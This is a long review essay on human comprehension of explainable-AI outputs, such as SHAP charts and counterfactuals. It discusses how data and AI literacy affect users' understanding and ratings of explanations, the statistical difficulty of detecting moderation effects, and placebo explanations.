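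The researchers trained a decision tree and a logistic regression on real diabetes data and assigned each participant to one of the two models. Both are simple enough to explain exactly, so the researchers could attribute misunderstandings to the reader and not to an explanation that misrepresented the model. Each participant saw four types of explanation, each about a different disease and a different person, so that nobody could carry information from one to the next.

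For each explanation, participants judged two statements as "true", "false" or "cannot infer". The explanation gave enough information to judge only one of them. With feature importance, for example, participants could tell whether glucose was the most important factor for the model, but not whether increasing someone's BMI and insulin would increase the predicted risk. The applicant's question about income is of the same kind as this second one.

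| Explanation | What participants saw | Correct on what it stated | Correct on what it left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision surface | A map of how one person's result changes as two features vary | 85% | about 24% |
| Feature importance | A bar chart of how much the model relies on each feature overall | 68% | about 20% |
| Counterfactual | A sentence with new values for two features that would change one person's result | 53% | 39% |
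| Model architecture | The tree itself, or the equation with a table of its coefficients | 50% | about 27% |

(Xuan and colleagues report the 39% directly. The other three figures in the last column are approximations that follow from their regression coefficients.)

For three of the four explanations, participants were right about the open statement less than a third of the time, which is worse than picking one of the three answers at random. So they weren't just guessing, and something about the explanations led them towards a definite answer. After seeing a decision surface or a counterfactual, people tended to assume that the two features it mentioned were the most important of the seven. With the decision tree, they tended to assume that the feature at the top mattered most, which isn't necessarily true.

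Participants who scored high on the stated information also made this mistake, and they did about as well on the open statements as those who scored low. In a separate experiment that Xuan and colleagues cite, people made the reverse mistake and drew conclusions about a whole model from explanations of single predictions.

Xuan and colleagues conclude that the explanations people understand best are also the most misleading. Participants rated decision surfaces and feature importance as the easiest to understand, but did worst on questions that those two explanations didn't contain enough information to answer. The evidence for this trade-off is weaker than the evidence that people over-interpret explanations in general, because someone who can't follow an equation might choose "cannot infer" even when the equation gives the answer. She would get that question wrong, but the same response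 would be correct when the equation doesn't give the answer, even if she didn't understand the explanation's limits.

The researchers checked whether less confident participants chose "cannot infer" more often. They chose it 1.95 times out of eight, barely more than the average of 1.88. But this comparison is between people, so the same person could still have chosen it more often for harder explanations. The statements also differed between explanations, and each participant judged only one open statement per type, so some of the differences may be due to wording.

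### Confidence in unsupported conclusions

Participants also rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. Their confidence averaged 72 on questions about information the explanations stated and 67 on questions about what the explanations left open, a small drop given how much worse they did on the second kind.

For stated information in all four explanations, people who answered correctly were more confident than people who didn't. For open statements, people who drew an unsupported conclusion were more confident than those who recognised that they couldn't tell. This second difference was statistically significant for feature importance and model architecture, but not for decision surfaces or counterfactuals.

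Part of the reversal may come from the answer options, since someone who feels unsure might naturally choose "cannot infer". Even so, the reversal means readers can't treat their confidence as a sign that a feature importance chart supports their conclusion. Xuan and colleagues suggest pairing explanations so that each provides information the other lacks, but they did not test this.

People also invent reasons when they are given none, so withholding explanations wouldn't solve the problem. *Interpreting Machine Learning Models With SHAP* (Molnar, 2023) describes Sepsis Watch, a system at Duke University's hospitals that warned staff when a patient might be developing sepsis but did not explain why. When doctors asked for reasons, the nurses who monitored the alerts pieced together their own from patients' charts. One nurse assumed that the model was reacting to particular words in the medical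 record, but its developers hadn't trained it on text.

### What education, graph literacy and machine learning knowledge predicted

Xuan and colleagues also tested whether some kinds of people understood the explanations better. Participants averaged 2.46 out of 4 on the four-item Short Graph Literacy Scale. They reported their education and rated their own knowledge of machine learning algorithms. The table combines the results in the text with Xuan and colleagues' regression estimates. Each figure for education and machine learning knowledge is the change in score for one step up that measure's scale.

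| Characteristic | Stated information (out of 4) | Information left open (out of 4) | Total (out of 8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph literacy | Correlation of −0.20 | No significant relationship | No significant relationship |
| Education | +0.50 | +0.17 | +0.33 |
| Machine learning knowledge | −0.62 (not significant) | +0.10 (not significant) | +0.14 (not significant) |

Education was the most consistent predictor. Each step up the five-level scale, which ran from less than high school to a graduate or professional degree, predicted an increase of 0.33 points. This amounts to a modest difference of about 1.3 points out of 8 between the lowest and highest levels. The regression also included age, gender, technical background, machine learning knowledge and experience of similar studies, but it explained only about 12% of the variation in total scores.

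The regression estimates for stated information need more care because that model also lets the effect of education vary with the other characteristics. Each estimate therefore applies to a particular baseline group, not to participants on average. For example, the estimate for having taken part in similar studies before is +1.35, but the average scores of people with and without that experience were 2.50 and 2.51. The estimate for a technical background is +2.31, but the averages were only 2.74 with one and 2.46 without. Scores rose with education among people without a technical background but fell with education among those with one, and the study doesn't establish why.

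Machine learning knowledge did not significantly predict any of the scores, but the sample was poor for detecting an effect because only seven of the 200 participants claimed even moderate knowledge. The estimate for total scores was +0.14 with a standard error of 0.14, so the data are compatible with no effect and also with one as large as education's. The study also measured knowledge with only a single self-rating.

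The strangest result is that people who did better on the graph literacy test did slightly worse on the stated information (a correlation of −0.20, which accounts for only 4% of the variation in scores). The short test's low reliability might hide a real benefit, but it wouldn't normally reverse it. If better graph readers had been more cautious and chosen "cannot infer" too often, they should also have done better on the open statements, but they did not. Two of the four explanations weren't ordinary graphs, which could help explain why graph literacy didn't help, but not why it was associated with lower scores.

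One unexpected correlation counts against assuming that graph skills are enough to understand an explanation, but it is not a good reason to think they make explanations harder to understand. Every participant saw explanations, so none of these results show whether explanations help some groups more than others.

### Mistakes by data scientists and lawyers

Technical training does not prevent misreadings either. Jalali, Haslhofer and colleagues (2023), in *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods*, studied 46 people with experience in machine learning or data science, most of whom had never used methods like SHAP and LIME. Twenty-two worked with SHAP charts and 24 with LIME charts. The charts explained a model that classified homes in Boston as low, medium or high in price.

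In a trial run, participants relied on what they already believed about features such as the crime rate instead of reading the chart. The researchers had to rename the features F1 to F5 to make people use the explanations. Ordinary users see the real names, so an answer that seems to show they understand the chart may come from common sense.

SHAP's changing scales also misled participants, who assumed that a longer bar meant more influence. The software drew long bars even when every contribution was small, so a bar for 0.02 on one chart could be as long as a bar for 0.20 on another. Eight participants said the charts had confused them and the inconsistent scales had "fooled" them, so they needed extra time to work out the real contributions. This is a decoding error, and a fixed scale would remove its cause.

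SHAP readers also struggled to find the value at which a feature began to make a class more likely. LIME charts helped with this by giving a range for each feature, but participants couldn't see why two homes in the same class had different ranges. For example, one low-price home might have the range 0.26 < F1 < 0.36 and another F1 < 0.26. LIME also showed when a value made the predicted class less likely, but not which of the other two classes became more likely.

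Some participants had trouble distinguishing what the model would predict from what was true. In one task, the researchers chose homes that the model had misclassified and asked participants what it would predict. Fifteen of the 22 SHAP readers tended to give the home's true price class rather than the class the model would predict. They may have judged the home sensibly, but the task was to anticipate the model's mistake.

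People were also poor judges of their own progress. After two early exercises, the researchers asked 20 participants which was harder. Fifteen chose the first, and one of them said that by the second it was clear how to use the charts. None of the 15 answered the second exercise correctly.

More experienced participants did better with SHAP, but less experienced ones did better with LIME. Participants who took longer on the LIME tasks scored higher, and the experienced, confident participants often worked faster. These patterns are only suggestive because each group had fewer than 25 people.

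Charts that show how features work together may be even harder to read. In a small evaluation of one such tool, *FINCH* (2025), all the participants were very experienced in machine learning, but they all struggled with the display of interactions. Three eventually felt they understood it. Some were also confused at first about what "uncertainty" referred to, and one took it to mean uncertainty in the model's prediction.

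*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) argues that there is no standard procedure for turning SHAP values into a statement about how a model behaves, so developers rely on their own ideas of what the values mean, which leaves room for confirmation bias. The paper cites fieldwork in which a data scientist responded to surprising feature importances by reminding colleagues that models don't process data as humans do. That is true, but it could be used to explain away almost any result, including one caused by an error in the data.

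Lawyers found SHAP charts difficult too. For *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) recruited experts in data protection law and automated decisions. Nine completed a questionnaire, answering as if they were the in-house legal consultant of a bank that refuses credit. One called the SHAP charts of individual decisions "too difficult for me", and two thought such charts might mislead people. In a follow-up interview, another said the explanations were hard to follow "even [for] me, who has read a paper or two".

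State and colleagues asked the experts for opinions but did not quiz them, so the study can't show how often the experts misread a chart or whether the colours, the base value or something else confused them. Some of the experts' complaints showed good judgment. Several pointed out that the global SHAP chart contained nothing about the individual customer. One suspected that the chart was misleading because moving money from savings to a checking account wouldn't improve a customer's chances of getting credit. That expert found the chart confusing but recognised that an important feature is not necessarily one that a customer can change to get a better result.

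## Whether more literate users find explanations more effective

People who rate their own AI literacy highly often rate AI explanations highly too. There is much less evidence of moderation, meaning that explanations raise their ratings more than other people's. The evidence on objective understanding is mixed. Managers with high self-rated literacy gained more than others from one kind of explanation, but in another study people who claimed more AI knowledge scored slightly lower. Nearly all of this research measures AI literacy, usually with self-ratings, so it is only indirect evidence about data literacy as a whole.

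### Explanations on a hiring dashboard

Kalff and Simbeck ran the most direct test, comparing a dashboard with and without explanations and measuring both ratings and understanding. They rebuilt the dashboard from a real product's advertising. It ranked job applicants without explaining the order, and the top applicant had a much lower skill match than those further down, so a manager would have good reason to want an explanation.

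All 410 managers rated this plain dashboard and took the five-statement quiz about it. They then did the same with a second version that included one of three explanations, chosen at random. One explanation was a simplified form of feature importance, which listed the important features but not how strongly each one counted. Another showed counterfactuals under the heading "What if?", and the third listed the model's ranking criteria.

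Kalff and Simbeck measured AI literacy with 15 self-rating items from SNAIL. They divided the scale into three equal ranges, which put 91 managers in the low group, 185 in the medium group and 134 in the high group.

Average ratings rose with every explanation, from 3.10 to 3.31 with important features, from 2.81 to 3.10 with counterfactuals and from 2.85 to 3.11 with the model's criteria. Ratings rose by 0.3 to 0.5 points in the medium-literacy group and by 0.3 to 0.4 in the high-literacy group, and all six gains were statistically significant. The low-literacy group's ratings rose by 0.2 to 0.3 points, but none of its three gains was significant. Kalff and Simbeck conclude that explanations improve managers' perceptions only if they have at least moderate AI literacy.

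The quiz scores followed a different pattern. The table shows the average number of correct answers out of five, before and after managers saw an explanation. Asterisks mark statistically significant changes.

| Explanation added | Low literacy | Medium literacy | High literacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Important features | 2.70 → 2.48 | 2.75 → 2.95 | 1.98 → 3.35* |
| Counterfactuals | 2.93 → 2.36* | 2.59 → 2.32 | 2.29 → 2.55 |
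| Model's criteria | 2.73 → 2.17* | 2.68 → 2.20* | 2.48 → 2.04* |

Only high-literacy managers who saw important features understood the dashboard significantly better. Showing the model's criteria made every group do worse, even though managers rated that version higher than the plain one.

### Whether the managers' gains really differed

The conclusion about ratings doesn't follow from these results. Low-literacy managers' ratings also rose, by nearly as much as other managers' did, but only about 30 low-literacy managers saw each explanation, compared with about 62 medium-literacy managers.

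The reported p-values allow a rough estimate of how much the difference in group size matters. With important features, the medium group's ratings rose by about 0.3 points with a p-value of 0.0055, which implies a standard error (the typical size of the chance error in an estimate) of about 0.11. If ratings vary as much in the smaller low group, its standard error would be about 0.16. A gain of exactly 0.3 points would then have a p-value of about 0.05, so an effect that is clearly significant in the medium group would be borderline in the low group.

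The low and medium groups' gains differed most for the model's criteria, by about 0.3 points. The standard error of such a difference would be about 0.19, so it could easily be due to chance. The ratings are therefore compatible with literacy making a moderate difference or none at all.

The quiz scores provide better evidence of moderation, although Kalff and Simbeck didn't test for it directly there either. With important features, high-literacy managers gained 1.37 points and low-literacy managers lost 0.22. This gap of 1.59 points is about four times its standard error, again worked out from the p-values, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

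An unusually low starting score probably explains part of the gap, but not all of it. Everyone began with the same plain dashboard, yet the high-literacy managers who later saw important features averaged 1.98 on it, while those in the other two conditions averaged 2.29 and 2.48. Kalff and Simbeck note that such a difference can arise by chance even with random assignment. Scores that are low by chance tend to rise on a second attempt regardless of the explanation shown. If these managers had started at 2.39, the average of the other two conditions, their gain would have been about 0.96 points, which would still be the largest in the experiment and about three standard errors better than the low-literacy group's result.

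Everyone also saw the plain dashboard first and nobody saw it twice, so practice, boredom or a second look might have changed the ratings and scores. These order effects could account for some of the general rise in ratings. If more literate managers learned more from answering the quiz the first time, that could also be mistaken for a moderating effect of literacy. But order can't explain why important features helped high-literacy managers while the model's criteria made them do worse, because both groups saw the dashboards in the same order.

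On the plain dashboard, managers who rated their own literacy high averaged the fewest correct answers, about 2.25, compared with 2.67 in the medium group and 2.79 in the low group. Kalff and Simbeck suspect overconfidence and recommend that future studies test AI knowledge. Starting from a lower score, the high group had more room to improve, but it did more than catch up. With important features, these managers averaged 3.35, the highest of any group on any dashboard.

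### Whether literate users need different charts

Literacy might also affect which explanation works best. People who are good with charts might get more out of a detailed explanation, while others might do better with a simple one. Collaris, Liang and colleagues (2026) expected to find this when they compared bar charts, waterfall plots and force plots in *Evaluating the utility of feature importance visualizations in SHAP*.

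The two experiments had 546 participants in total. Participants rated their own familiarity with visualizations, cognitive skills and knowledge of AI. They then saw two of the three kinds of chart, each explaining a model's predicted price for a home in Boston, and answered nine questions about each chart. Two questions were about which features mattered most, four were about whether a feature raised or lowered the price, and three required adding features' contributions together.

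Force plots did worst in the first experiment. Collaris and colleagues' regression implies that a typical participant would correctly answer about 87% of the questions on the most important features with a bar chart and 77% with a force plot. Waterfall plots did no better than bar charts overall, even though their layout shows how the contributions add up. For the second experiment, the researchers flipped the waterfall plot to read from top to bottom and moved the force plot's positive contributions to the right. Neither change significantly improved understanding.

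Self-rated visual skill and AI knowledge did not significantly change which chart worked best or which questions people could answer. Self-rated cognitive skill had a few small effects, but they didn't fit the prediction. People who rated themselves higher did somewhat better at adding contributions with a bar chart, but not with a waterfall plot.

In the combined data, people who reported more AI knowledge found the charts slightly more informative but answered slightly fewer questions correctly. Accuracy was about 2.3 percentage points lower, or a fifth of a question out of nine, for each additional unit of the AI knowledge score. That difference is too small to matter much in practice, but the combination of higher ratings and lower accuracy is unusual because people who found the charts more informative generally answered more questions correctly.

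Collaris and colleagues recommend bar charts for all users, regardless of visual literacy, cognitive skill or AI experience, but their evidence doesn't support such a broad claim. They measured skills with self-ratings. Everyone in the first experiment had at least a bachelor's degree, and they recruited people with similar demographics for the second. People who struggle with ordinary bar charts, for whom the choice of chart might matter most, were unlikely to take part.

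Even these well-educated participants mistook a contribution for a forecast, as described earlier. When asked what would happen to the predicted price if a feature increased, 91% expected the price to rise or fall. Collaris and colleagues suspect that participants relied on common sense, such as the belief that more crime lowers house prices.

Everyone in these experiments saw charts, so the results can't show whether having an explanation at all helps literate users more.

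### People with and without an AI background

Training in AI seems to affect which explanations people prefer. Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2022), in *The Who in Explainable AI*, revised as *The Who in XAI* (2024), compared 96 American students taking an AI course with 53 online workers who had no AI background. They formed the groups using both a knowledge test and self-ratings. The students averaged 4.73 out of 5 on the test and the workers 0.91, a far larger difference than among participants in a typical survey.

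Participants imagined that they were stranded on another planet and depended on robots to bring them food across a field of rolling boulders and a river of lava. They watched videos of three robots that made identical moves but explained them differently:

- One gave reasons in ordinary language, such as having to wait for a gap between the boulders.
- One only described its move, with sentences such as "I will stand still."
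- One displayed a list of unlabelled numbers. These were the system's estimates of how good each possible move was, but participants weren't told so.

They then ranked the robots on how understandable their explanations were, how intelligent and friendly they seemed, how much confidence they inspired and how much each deserved a second chance after failing.

The students preferred the robot that gave reasons to the other two on all five questions. On friendliness, the online workers preferred it to the robot that described its moves, but they had no significant preference between the two on the other four questions. Some workers found the plain descriptions reassuring because they confirmed that the robot was doing what it said it would.

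Across all five questions, the students had about twice the workers' odds of ranking the robot with numbers higher, and about half the workers' odds of ranking the robot with plain descriptions higher. The groups did not differ significantly in how they ranked the robot that gave reasons.

The students preferred the numbers even when they didn't understand them. They found the plain descriptions easier to understand but thought the robot with numbers was more intelligent. A few worked out that each number stood for a possible move, and fewer still guessed what the values meant. Others assumed they could use the numbers to find faults later. One explained, "As an engineer, I want to fix things." Some of the workers also thought the numbers were a sign of intelligence, and one thought so precisely because they couldn't understand them.

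Ehsan and colleagues had participants rank the robots without ties, so the results show that the groups had different preferences, but not that one group found explanations more effective. The rankings could have been the same even if every student had found all three explanations twice as useful as every worker did. AI training may not be the only reason for the differences, since the students and the online workers probably also differed in age, education and experience of research studies.

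### Literacy and the feeling of understanding

The clearest statistical evidence of moderation comes from a survey reported in *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* (Rehman, 2026). It asked 342 AI users in South Korea to think of an AI system they had used, and did not show them any explanations. Respondents rated how well the system explained its outputs, how well they understood it and how much they knew about AI in general, with three items for each.

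People who thought their system explained itself well also tended to feel that they understood it, and this relationship was stronger among people with higher self-rated AI literacy. With all the scores expressed in standard deviations, and L standing for AI literacy, the results were approximately:

change in felt understanding per unit of perceived explainability = 0.349 + 0.192L

A one-unit increase in perceived explainability was associated with a 0.54 increase in felt understanding for people one standard deviation above the average in AI literacy, but only a 0.16 increase for people one standard deviation below it. The interaction between literacy and explainability had a coefficient of 0.192 (95% confidence interval 0.119 to 0.268), so chance is unlikely to explain this difference. Literacy itself had no significant relationship with felt understanding once Rehman accounted for this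 interaction and the other ratings.

One interpretation is that people need some knowledge of AI to make use of an explanation. Another is that people with more AI literacy chose different systems. Judging a medical tool with detailed explanations is very different from judging a film recommender, and Rehman did not record which systems people had in mind. People who know little about AI may also find it hard to judge how well a system explains itself. Their ratings would then be less reliable, which would weaken the relationship in that group even if explanations helped everyone equally. The questionnaire was in English, which could have had a similar effect among people who found it difficult to follow.

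A habit of giving high ratings is a less convincing explanation, because it wouldn't normally make the relationship between two ratings steeper for people who score high on a third.

The larger problem is that felt understanding is itself a perception. Rehman states that the survey did not test comprehension and that people may overestimate what they understand. The result is therefore evidence about perceived effectiveness and does not show that AI literacy helps people learn from explanations.

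A much smaller study suggests that tested ability could matter more than self-rated expertise. *The Role of Individual User Differences in Interpretable and Explainable Machine Learning* (Gleaves, Schwartz and Broniatowski, 2020) analysed data from 38 people who had tried software that builds machine learning models automatically. The participants took two numeracy tests and a cognitive reflection test, which uses puzzles with a tempting wrong answer, and rated their own data science expertise and ability with numbers.

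People who did better on the tests were more likely to report that they could make sense of the software's output. Self-ratings of expertise did not help predict this. But Gleaves and colleagues had data from only 38 people and used those same data to choose which predictors to keep, so the result may not hold up in another sample. They also relied on users' own reports of whether the output made sense.

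Research on recommender systems has looked more closely at visualization literacy. A table in the survey *Whom do Explanations Serve?* (2024) lists at least four studies in which visualization literacy affected outcomes such as trust and the perceived quality of explanations. One study accounts for most of the outcomes listed, so there is less independent evidence than their number might suggest.

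### Literacy and following an AI's advice

Users' actions can differ from their ratings. Kühl, Meske and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Role of Explainability and AI Literacy in User Compliance*, asked people to guess the ages of strangers in photographs. Participants judged five photographs without help, then five with an AI's estimate. Two of the three groups then judged five more with both an estimate and an explanation. The explanation was either a bar chart of the probabilities the model gave to different ages or an overlay marking the parts of the face that influenced the estimate.

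The researchers measured AI literacy by asking people to rate their own AI skill and AI use. Their main outcome was compliance, or how close a person's guess was to the AI's estimate. People's guesses moved closer to the AI's when they saw explanations, but people with higher AI literacy complied less overall.

Kühl and colleagues found that AI literacy was related to compliance in two opposing ways. More literate people said they had a clearer idea of how the AI worked, and people with a clearer idea complied more. Multiplying the two standardized estimates, 0.271 and 0.200, gives an indirect effect of about +0.05. The direct relationship between literacy and compliance was −0.19, so the overall relationship was about −0.14. The researchers suggest that people who know more about AI are also more aware that it makes mistakes.

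The explanations may have been just as effective for literate people, even though these people complied less with the AI's estimates. Someone who ignores a bad estimate complies less but makes a better decision, and may find an explanation very useful because it shows that the AI is wrong.

Kühl and colleagues also divided participants into 228 people with low AI literacy and 333 with high AI literacy. The type of explanation had a significant effect on compliance only in the high-literacy group. They conclude that explanations did not influence people with low literacy, who may not have known what to do with them. But the analysis compared only the two explanations, the bar chart and the overlay, with each other, so both could have influenced low-literacy participants equally. The comparison between literacy groups also has the same weakness as Kalff and Simbeck's.

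### Why moderation is hard to detect

Studies of moderation need far more people than studies of whether an explanation works on average. Suppose N people rate the bank's loan tool from earlier, half of them more literate and half less. A random half of the people at each literacy level see an explanation, which makes four groups of N/4 people. Ratings have the same standard deviation, σ, in every group.

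To estimate the explanation's average effect, researchers compare the N/2 people who saw it with the N/2 who didn't:

standard error of the average effect = √(σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2)) = 2σ/√N

To estimate moderation, they subtract one group's gain from the other's. This calculation uses four averages, each from only N/4 people, and the chance errors in all four add up:

standard error of the moderation = √(4 × σ²/(N/4)) = 4σ/√N

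The standard error of the moderation estimate is twice as large as that of the average effect. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so researchers need four times as many people to detect moderation as to detect an average effect of the same size.

In practice the difference is usually greater, because moderation tends to be smaller than the average effect. Detecting moderation half as large as the average effect requires 16 times as many people as detecting the average effect. In the earlier example, the explanation raised literate users' ratings by 0.5 points and other users' by 0.2, so the average gain was 0.35 and the moderation was 0.3. If ratings have a standard deviation of 1, a study needs about 260 people for an 80% chance of detecting the average gain and about 1,400 for the same chance of detecting the moderation. If only 22% of participants are in the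 less literate group, as in Kalff and Simbeck's sample, detecting the moderation requires about 2,000.

These numbers are smaller if everyone rates the tool both with and without an explanation, because each person serves as their own comparison, but the ratio of four to one stays the same. Kalff and Simbeck used this design, but only about 30 low-literacy and 45 high-literacy managers saw each explanation. Based on the variation implied by their p-values, the difference between the two groups' gains had to be at least about 0.56 points for them to have an 80% chance of detecting it. This is roughly twice the average gain from any of their explanations.

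If a sample has half the usual spread of literacy, the standard error for moderation doubles, which multiplies the required sample size by another four. An unreliable literacy measure, such as the short graph literacy test, has a similar effect.

These calculations weaken the case that literacy makes no difference to which chart works best. Collaris and colleagues estimated that they needed about 288 people to compare their three charts. By the fourfold rule, they would need about 1,150 to detect an equally large difference between literate and less literate users, but they had 546. Asking each person 18 questions makes the estimates more precise, while sampling graduates makes them less precise. A non-significant result does not establish that two effects are equal, as *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) notes about one of its own comparisons. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* did find, however, that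 more frequent users of explanation tools gained less perceived understanding from AI-written explanations of charts.

### Why the studies disagree

The studies differ in how they measured literacy, what they compared and which outcome they examined, as the table shows.

| Study | Measure of literacy | Comparison | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalff and Simbeck | Self-rated AI literacy | Explanation or none | Ratings and a quiz |
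| Collaris and colleagues | Self-rated visual skill, cognitive skill and AI knowledge | Three charts | Ratings and a quiz |
| Ehsan and colleagues | AI coursework, knowledge test and self-ratings | Three styles of explanation | Rankings |
| Rehman | Self-rated AI literacy | Systems that users thought explained themselves more or less well | Felt understanding |
| Kühl and colleagues | Self-rated AI skill and use | Explanation or none, and two types of explanation | Agreement with the AI |
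| Gleaves and colleagues | Tests of numeracy and cognitive reflection, and self-rated expertise | None | Users' reports that output made sense |

Rehman probably found moderation where Collaris and colleagues did not because the two studies measured different things. Rehman examined whether AI literacy strengthens the link between two perceptions, while Collaris and colleagues examined whether it changes how well people read one chart compared with another. Both results could be true, since knowing about AI might make people feel that an explanation has helped them without changing which chart they read better.

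Much of the apparent conflict between ratings and compliance also comes from differences in measurement, since someone can find an explanation informative and still reject the AI's advice. People who rated their own AI literacy higher tended to find explanations more informative in Collaris and colleagues' data, but tended to agree with the AI less in the age-guessing experiment.

The disagreement about understanding is more likely to come from the tasks. Kalff and Simbeck gave managers a short list of important features, with no numbers to add up, and quizzed them about a hiring dashboard. Collaris and colleagues asked people to work out signs and sums from a SHAP chart. General knowledge of AI might help a manager see how a list of features relates to a ranking, but it is less obvious why it would help anyone add contributions to a house price. Kalff and Simbeck also measured improvement,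 while Collaris and colleagues measured the level of people's scores. On the plain dashboard, Kalff and Simbeck's high-literacy managers did worse than other managers, which is consistent with Collaris and colleagues' finding.

AI background mattered in Ehsan and colleagues' study, but AI knowledge hardly mattered in Collaris and colleagues'. Differences in the samples and materials could both explain this. Ehsan and colleagues compared people from opposite ends of the range, while Collaris and colleagues recruited graduates and relied on whatever differences existed among them. The robots' explanations also differed more from each other than the charts did. A reason, a plain description and a list of unlabelled numbers give very different information, whereas a bar chart and a waterfall plot show the same contributions in different arrangements.

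There is too little evidence on tested literacy to tell whether self-ratings are the main problem. Gleaves and colleagues found that people who did better on numeracy and reasoning tests reported making more sense of a system's output. Xuan and colleagues tested graph literacy in a larger sample, but measured understanding rather than perceptions. Neither study compared people who saw an explanation with people who didn't. To show whether data-literate users gain more from explanations, a study would need to make that comparison, test literacy, and use a large, varied sample.

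## Why users' ratings and their understanding can differ

A user's rating of how clear or useful an explanation is reflects more than what she learned from it. The refused loan applicant might rate her chart highly because it was easy to read, looked good, resembled charts she already knew or was full of numbers. Her rating might also depend on how much she trusted AI beforehand and whether she liked what the chart showed. Data literacy could strengthen or weaken each of these influences, but few researchers have measured it alongside them.

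### Attractive, easy and familiar formats

The best evidence on attractiveness concerns medical information, not AI. In *The Lure of Beauty*, Gaissmaier, Tiede and Garcia-Retamero (2023) gave 160 students at a Spanish university information about the benefits and side effects of three painkillers, either as numbers or as graphs. Half of the students chose a format after seeing a brief example of each, and the others got one at random. Everyone answered the same questions twice, first with the information in front of them and then from memory two hours later.

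Students who could choose between graphs and numbers averaged 71.7%, and those who could not averaged 70.8%, in an experiment large enough to detect a difference of about six percentage points. If people choose the format they understand better, the students with a choice should have scored higher. Having a choice seemed to help with exact figures (67.0% against 61.9%), though that result depended partly on how the data were analysed. Of the 80 students with a choice, the 50 who picked graphs were no better at reading them than the 30 who picked numbers.

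Students who could choose their format rated it more attractive than students who could not, at 3.70 out of 5 against 3.35. Gaissmaier and colleagues conclude that people choose largely by attractiveness. But the students gave these ratings after choosing, and people tend to like things more once they have chosen them.

The format itself mattered a great deal to some students, as their average scores show.

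| Graph literacy | Numbers | Graphs |
|---|---|---|
| Lower | 76.2% | 66.7% |
| Higher | 70.3% | 77.4% |

In one experiment, students' graph literacy affected what they learned from a format but not how much they liked it. Students with lower graph literacy did significantly worse with graphs, while the advantage of graphs for the other students could be due to chance. Graph literacy made no difference to how attractive students found the format or how accessible they found the information. The accessibility score combined ratings such as comprehensibility and usefulness, and it was mostly unrelated to knowledge.

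Familiarity may also raise ratings. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* cites earlier research in which familiar, simple and attractive charts increased trust the most. Data literacy could strengthen this effect, because experienced readers are familiar with more kinds of chart. It could also weaken the effect if those readers have learned to look for flaws in charts that seem neat and simple.

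Explanations that are hard to take in may reduce users' trust. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) compares ways of explaining the behaviour of software agents programmed with beliefs, goals and intentions. Full explanations led to less trust than no explanation, perhaps because they were too long or complex. Contrastive explanations, which give the reason for one action instead of another, led to more trust than full ones, but participants did not consistently prefer them. Asking only about preference would have missed this difference in trust.

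### Placebo explanations

A placebo explanation has the form of an explanation but no useful content. For example, the bank could tell its applicant, "Our system refused your application because it did not meet the system's criteria." The idea comes from social psychology, where researchers found that people are more likely to agree to a request if it comes with a justification, even an empty one.

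In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues had people use a nutrition recommender with real explanations, placebo explanations or none. They found that people trusted the system about as much with placebo explanations as with real ones. However, only 30 people took part, so the experiment could have missed even a large difference between the groups.

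*Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) describes a larger experiment in which 189 Americans worked out the best age to start claiming Social Security, the US public pension. Participants practised on ten cases and saw the right answer after each. One group also got explanations with useful information, another got placebo explanations and a third got none. All three groups then did ten more cases without help. The group that had seen useful explanations made significantly smaller errors than the placebo group, which did no better than the group without explanations.

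Shymanski and colleagues report that users found the useful and placebo explanations equally satisfying, although with 63 people in each group they could easily have missed a difference in satisfaction of less than half a standard deviation. Even so, the test revealed a difference that did not show up in the ratings, as in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*.

Empty explanations don't always persuade users to trust an AI. In the experiment in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019), explanations never raised users' reported trust, and users distrusted the worst classifier whatever explanation came with it. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people to judge whether Eurovision songs had been winners or losers. Fewer people followed the AI when it gave bogus explanations than when it gave none.

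One possible reason for the conflict is that people have opinions about songs, but few know the best age to claim a pension. Knowing the subject may therefore protect people from bad advice better than skill with charts does. *Right, No Matter Why* (2023) cites research in which plausible advice led people to trust incorrect information, especially when they lacked prior knowledge.

Some users hardly read explanations. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025), participants predicted whether university students would drop out, then saw an AI's suggestion and could change their answer. In one explanation, the researchers hid an instruction to choose the wrong option, and 87% of participants missed it. Participants spent less than five seconds on the explanation in 44.8% of cases.

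Participants' accuracy rose from 65.5% to 72.3% after they saw the AI's suggestions, so they weren't simply careless. In the case with the hidden instruction, the AI's suggestion matched everyone's first choice, which gave them little reason to read on. The time participants spent did not differ significantly between those with and without AI experience. Ratings from users like these can reflect little of an explanation's content.

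### Faith in numbers and prior trust in AI

Numbers can make an explanation seem credible even to people who can't interpret them. In Ehsan and colleagues' experiment, for example, AI students thought the robot with unlabelled numbers was the most intelligent. Technical training may strengthen this trust in numbers by giving people reason to expect them to be useful. Asking where numbers come from, which is also part of data literacy, should weaken it, but the experiment did not measure that skill. But adding numbers doesn't always increase trust. When Kaufman and colleagues added exact values to charts of a biased model, trust fell slightly.

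Users may also rate an explanation highly because they already trusted the system. *Right, No Matter Why* cites research in which people tended to trust an algorithm's recommendations without knowing how it worked. Ratings collected before users see an explanation, like those Kalff and Simbeck gathered, can separate the effect of prior trust from that of the explanation. AI literacy could lower prior trust by making people more aware of errors, as Kühl and colleagues suggest, or raise it by making AI more familiar.

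### The illusion of explanatory depth

People often feel that they understand how something works until they have to explain it. In 2002, the psychologists Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. In their experiments, people rated how well they understood devices and natural phenomena, tried to explain them, answered a diagnostic question and then read an expert's description. Their ratings fell over the course of these steps. Later researchers found the same effect for voting and mental disorders.

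The illusion of explanatory depth is weaker for facts, procedures and stories than for how things work. It is easy to check whether you know the capital of France, but much harder to know what a complete explanation of a bicycle would include. People who can name the pedals, chain and gears may mistake this for knowing how the parts work together. In the same way, a loan applicant who can name a model's inputs may think she knows how the model combines them. *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* (2025) identifies the illusion as the main bias behind inferences that an explanation doesn't support, like those that Xuan and colleagues' participants confidently made.

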